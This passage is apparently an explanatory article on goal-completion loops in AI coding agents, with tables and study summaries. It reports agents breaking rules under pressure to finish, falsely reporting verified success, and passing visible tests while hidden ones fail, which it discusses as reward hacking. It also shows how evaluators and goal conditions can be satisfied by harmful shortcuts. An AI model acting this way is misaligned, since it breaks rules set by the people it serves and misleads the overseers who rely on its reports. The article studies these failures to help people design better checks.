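| Who checks | Codex itself | A second, smaller model | A separate grader |
| What the checker relies on | Files, commands, test results and logs | The conversation so far | The work and the rubric |
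| Limit on the length of the run | Token budget | A clause in the condition | Number of rounds |
| Result if the goal proves unreachable | Codex reports what is blocking it | "Impossible" | The rounds run out |

Each arrangement has a different weakness. Codex can look at everything but judges its own work. Claude Code's evaluator is independent but depends on what the working agent has shown it. The Outcomes grader examines the product, which may not show how the agent made it. For example, a finished spreadsheet doesn't show whether the agent deleted somebody's old version while making it.

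Other developers let the user choose. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an open-source harness from Huawei with a Goal Mode in which the agent, a separate evaluator or both can assess the work. After each round t, the assessment Φ(t) is "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and the run stops at

T = the first t at which Φ(t) is not "continue" or a hard limit is reached.

The software keeps the hard limits on attempts, time and resources separate from the assessment. A run that hits a limit ends while Φ is still "continue", so nobody can mistake it for a success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness scored 87.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. However, Huawei's team didn't measure how much Goal Mode contributed to this score.

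### Under 120 milliseconds

OpenAI's main example concerns an online shop whose checkout is too slow. The p95 latency is the time within which the server answers 95% of requests. The goal requires two things to be true together:

done = (p95 latency < 120 ms) and (all correctness tests pass).

| p95 latency | Correctness tests | Is the goal met? |
|---|---|---|
| 135 ms | All pass | No, the checkout is still too slow |
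| 110 ms | One fails | No, the change has broken something |
| Unknown, because the benchmark won't run | All pass | No, and Codex should report the obstacle |
| 110 ms | All pass | Yes |

If the latency began at 180 ms, cutting it to 135 ms gets three-quarters of the way to the 120 ms target but still fails the condition. Unlike a robot learning from a 1-or-0 reward, Codex can read the latency in the benchmark output, keep the change that helped and look for ways to cut the remaining 15 ms.

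Many outcomes that meet the condition are ones the shop's owner would reject. Suppose requests took 150 ms on average before the agent's work, and afterwards 95 of every 100 take 100 ms and the other five take 10 seconds. The p95 latency is 100 ms, so the agent has met the goal, but the average has risen to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595 ms, about four times what it was.

Codex could also store prices for an hour instead of looking them up each time, so that some customers pay an outdated price. It could switch off the log that the accountants use, or double the server bill. All of these changes pass unless a correctness test covers them.

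OpenAI's fuller version of the goal limits Codex to the checkout service, the benchmark's test data and related tests, but it doesn't require the benchmark and tests to stay unchanged. Anthropic's advice on conditions includes an example of such a requirement, "no other test file is modified".

### Which parts of a goal describe an end state

OpenAI recommends six parts for a strong goal. Only the outcome is purely a description of an end state.

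| Part | In the checkout example | Does it describe an end state? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | p95 latency is below 120 ms | Yes |
| Verification surface | The checkout benchmark proves it | No, it says how to find out whether the state holds |
| Constraints | The correctness tests keep passing | Partly, since a final test run can check this one but not every constraint |
| Boundaries | Use only the checkout service, test data and related tests | No, it limits the means |
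| Iteration policy | After each attempt, record the change, the result and the best next experiment | No, it guides the choice of actions |
| Blocked stop condition | If no valid path remains, stop and report what was tried | No, it says what to do if the state is out of reach |

OpenAI's template includes information that a bare goal condition leaves out. It has separate places for what must hold at the end, what must hold throughout and what to do along the way. Participants in Rani and colleagues' user study did not have these separate places.

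Sometimes nobody knows in advance whether the obvious outcome is possible, so the goal needs to specify a different one. OpenAI asked Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on neural networks that manage financial risk. *Deep Hedging* doesn't supply the random seeds, the generated training data or the trained networks, so Codex couldn't reproduce it exactly. If the goal had been "Reproduce the paper", Codex would have had to either keep working forever or overstate its results. OpenAI instead set the goal of attempting every main result and reporting separately what Codex had reproduced, what it had approximated and what it couldn't check. Codex could complete that task, and it produced a partial, approximate reproduction labelled as such.

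### What developers complained about before

A completion condition addresses only some of the ways coding agents have disappointed their users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, just before the goal commands arrived. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. Two people checked a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

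| Problem | Share of episodes | Common cause or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 73.68% of these were failures to follow a clear instruction |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 44.10% of these followed an underspecified request |
| The agent reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 27.56% of these also involved a broken constraint |

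An episode could count under more than one heading. The percentages don't measure how often sessions go wrong, because the total includes only sessions with complaints.

A well-written condition should help most with underspecified requests. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages. The condition "The results appear on numbered pages of 20" would have ruled that out. But the agent misread an underspecified request in only about 12% of all episodes (0.4410 × 0.2695). In about 28%, it broke constraints it had clearly received, and restating those constraints in a goal does not guarantee that the agent will follow them.

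Developers were also checking the agent's work, as a grader would. Among problems with a recorded outcome, the agent corrected only 3% without being told and 91% after the developer objected. An unattended agent has only the automatic check to flag problems. Over the period, problems became less frequent per message, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

The study covers only developers who chose to publish their logs, and it misses any fault that a developer fixed without mentioning it. Its findings about causes are less certain than its findings about problems, since the model's labels for causes matched the experts' in 72% of a sample.

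### Evidence that the loops help

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often with Outcomes than in an ordinary prompting loop, by up to 10 points, and that the difference was greatest on the most difficult tasks. It also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the baseline success rates, and "up to" describes the best case. Still, checking the work again against written criteria plausibly helps most with documents, where the usual fault is a missing element that the rubric names.

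As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of Codex Goals, Claude Code's goal command or Outcomes with ordinary prompting, but researchers have tested similar loops.

In *LoopsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, agents halted early less often and made more partial progress when an outer loop kept them working. They still fully completed few projects, because later parts depended on earlier ones that they had left unfinished. *Push Your Agent* (2026) used tasks with a countable target. Control programs that only refused to accept an early finish completed none of the tasks, while programs that kept track of the outstanding items completed 25–50%. An agent told that the condition is not yet met therefore also needs to know what is missing, which favours checks that return specific reasons, as both of Anthropic's do.

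### Persistence and other people's rules

Pressure to finish can also make an agent break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could complete in full only by breaking a rule. The right response was to do the permitted part, stop and report. In one set of runs, the models received only the task. In the other, they also received instructions to continue until the work was fully done, and up to six automatic messages to resume if they stopped early.

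| Where the rule appeared | Broken in ordinary runs | Broken in persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In one task, a research grant needed two signatures and had only one. The model stopped twice, but after the second automatic message it noted that an exceptional payment route was for payments a bank had returned, then used that route anyway. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, the same model followed it through all six messages.

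In 98.3% of the persistent runs in which an AM-Bench agent broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used an office tool, so ignorance explains few of these violations. Half of the additional violations came before any automatic message, so an instruction to finish at all costs was enough to cause them. Models also differed widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

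These rates don't predict what happens in ordinary work, where goals and rules seldom conflict so directly, and the study didn't test any of the three commercial products. Its instruction did resemble OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex, which asks for an objective "without stopping until" an end state holds. Models broke rules in documents about five times as often as the same rules in the instruction, so as a precaution, users can copy important rules from the handbook into the goal. They can also say that stopping with a report is acceptable, as OpenAI's blocked stop condition does, though Lee and colleagues didn't test whether this reduces violations.

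### Reports of success on failed work

How far a user can trust an agent's own verdict depends on the agent and the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) examined all 45 failures of one system, the openJiuwen harness with the model Kimi K3, on 63 hard command-line tasks. In 35 of the failed runs the agent wrote a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. If all 18 successful runs also ended with such a report, a reader who believed the reports would have been right in 18 of 53 cases, or 34%.

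The agents had usually checked the wrong thing. One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. The agent wrote its own model of the console to compare against. After fixing most of the errors, it compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The benchmark's grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Claude Code's evaluator, reading that conversation, would have seen a measured difference of zero and could have caught the mistake only by noticing that the frame numbers differed.

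The harness asked the agent to recheck all requirements before finishing. In the runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, this request never changed the result, and for the console chip the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. They don't list Goal Mode among the components they used, so the study isn't a test of it, but it suggests that an agent's audit of its own work adds little unless it brings in new evidence. Checking the work was hard in these tasks because the agents couldn't see the tests that would decide their success, whereas a user who writes "all tests in test/auth pass" has supplied the test.

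Stronger models judge their own work more accurately. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot, and a hidden program then checked whether the robot had done the task. Each system made 75 attempts and could end an attempt by declaring success or failure.

| System | Failed attempts | False claims of success among them | Success claims that were true |
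|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 15.0% | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 26.8% | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 38 | 34.2% | 36 of 49 (73%) |

Some failed attempts ended without any claim because the agent reached a limit on time or tool calls. GPT-6 Astra's claims were right more often partly because it succeeded more often, but it also reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, compared with 29% and 37% for the two Claude systems. Both companies have since released newer models. Judging a robot's grip from camera images is also a different skill from reading test results.

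### Passing the tests with unfinished software

A coding agent can truthfully report that all the tests pass even though the software doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often this happens on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which covered the required features one at a time. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, as the written specification required.

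Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search strategies. The largest gap in any run was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines, where the software passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and more rounds of work didn't reliably help.

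Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. The term covers both deliberate cheating and failure from lack of ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating, and it counts only solutions in which a monitor finds signs of an exploit. The share of agents that set out to fool the tests is therefore smaller than the gaps suggest.

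The distinction matters to someone who trains models, but less to a user whose completion condition is "all tests pass", because either way the loop ends with software that fails in use. For an online shop, separate tests might confirm that the discount, the basket and payment each work, while no test covers buying a discounted item. Adding that purchase to the condition gives the agent a reason to make the parts work together.
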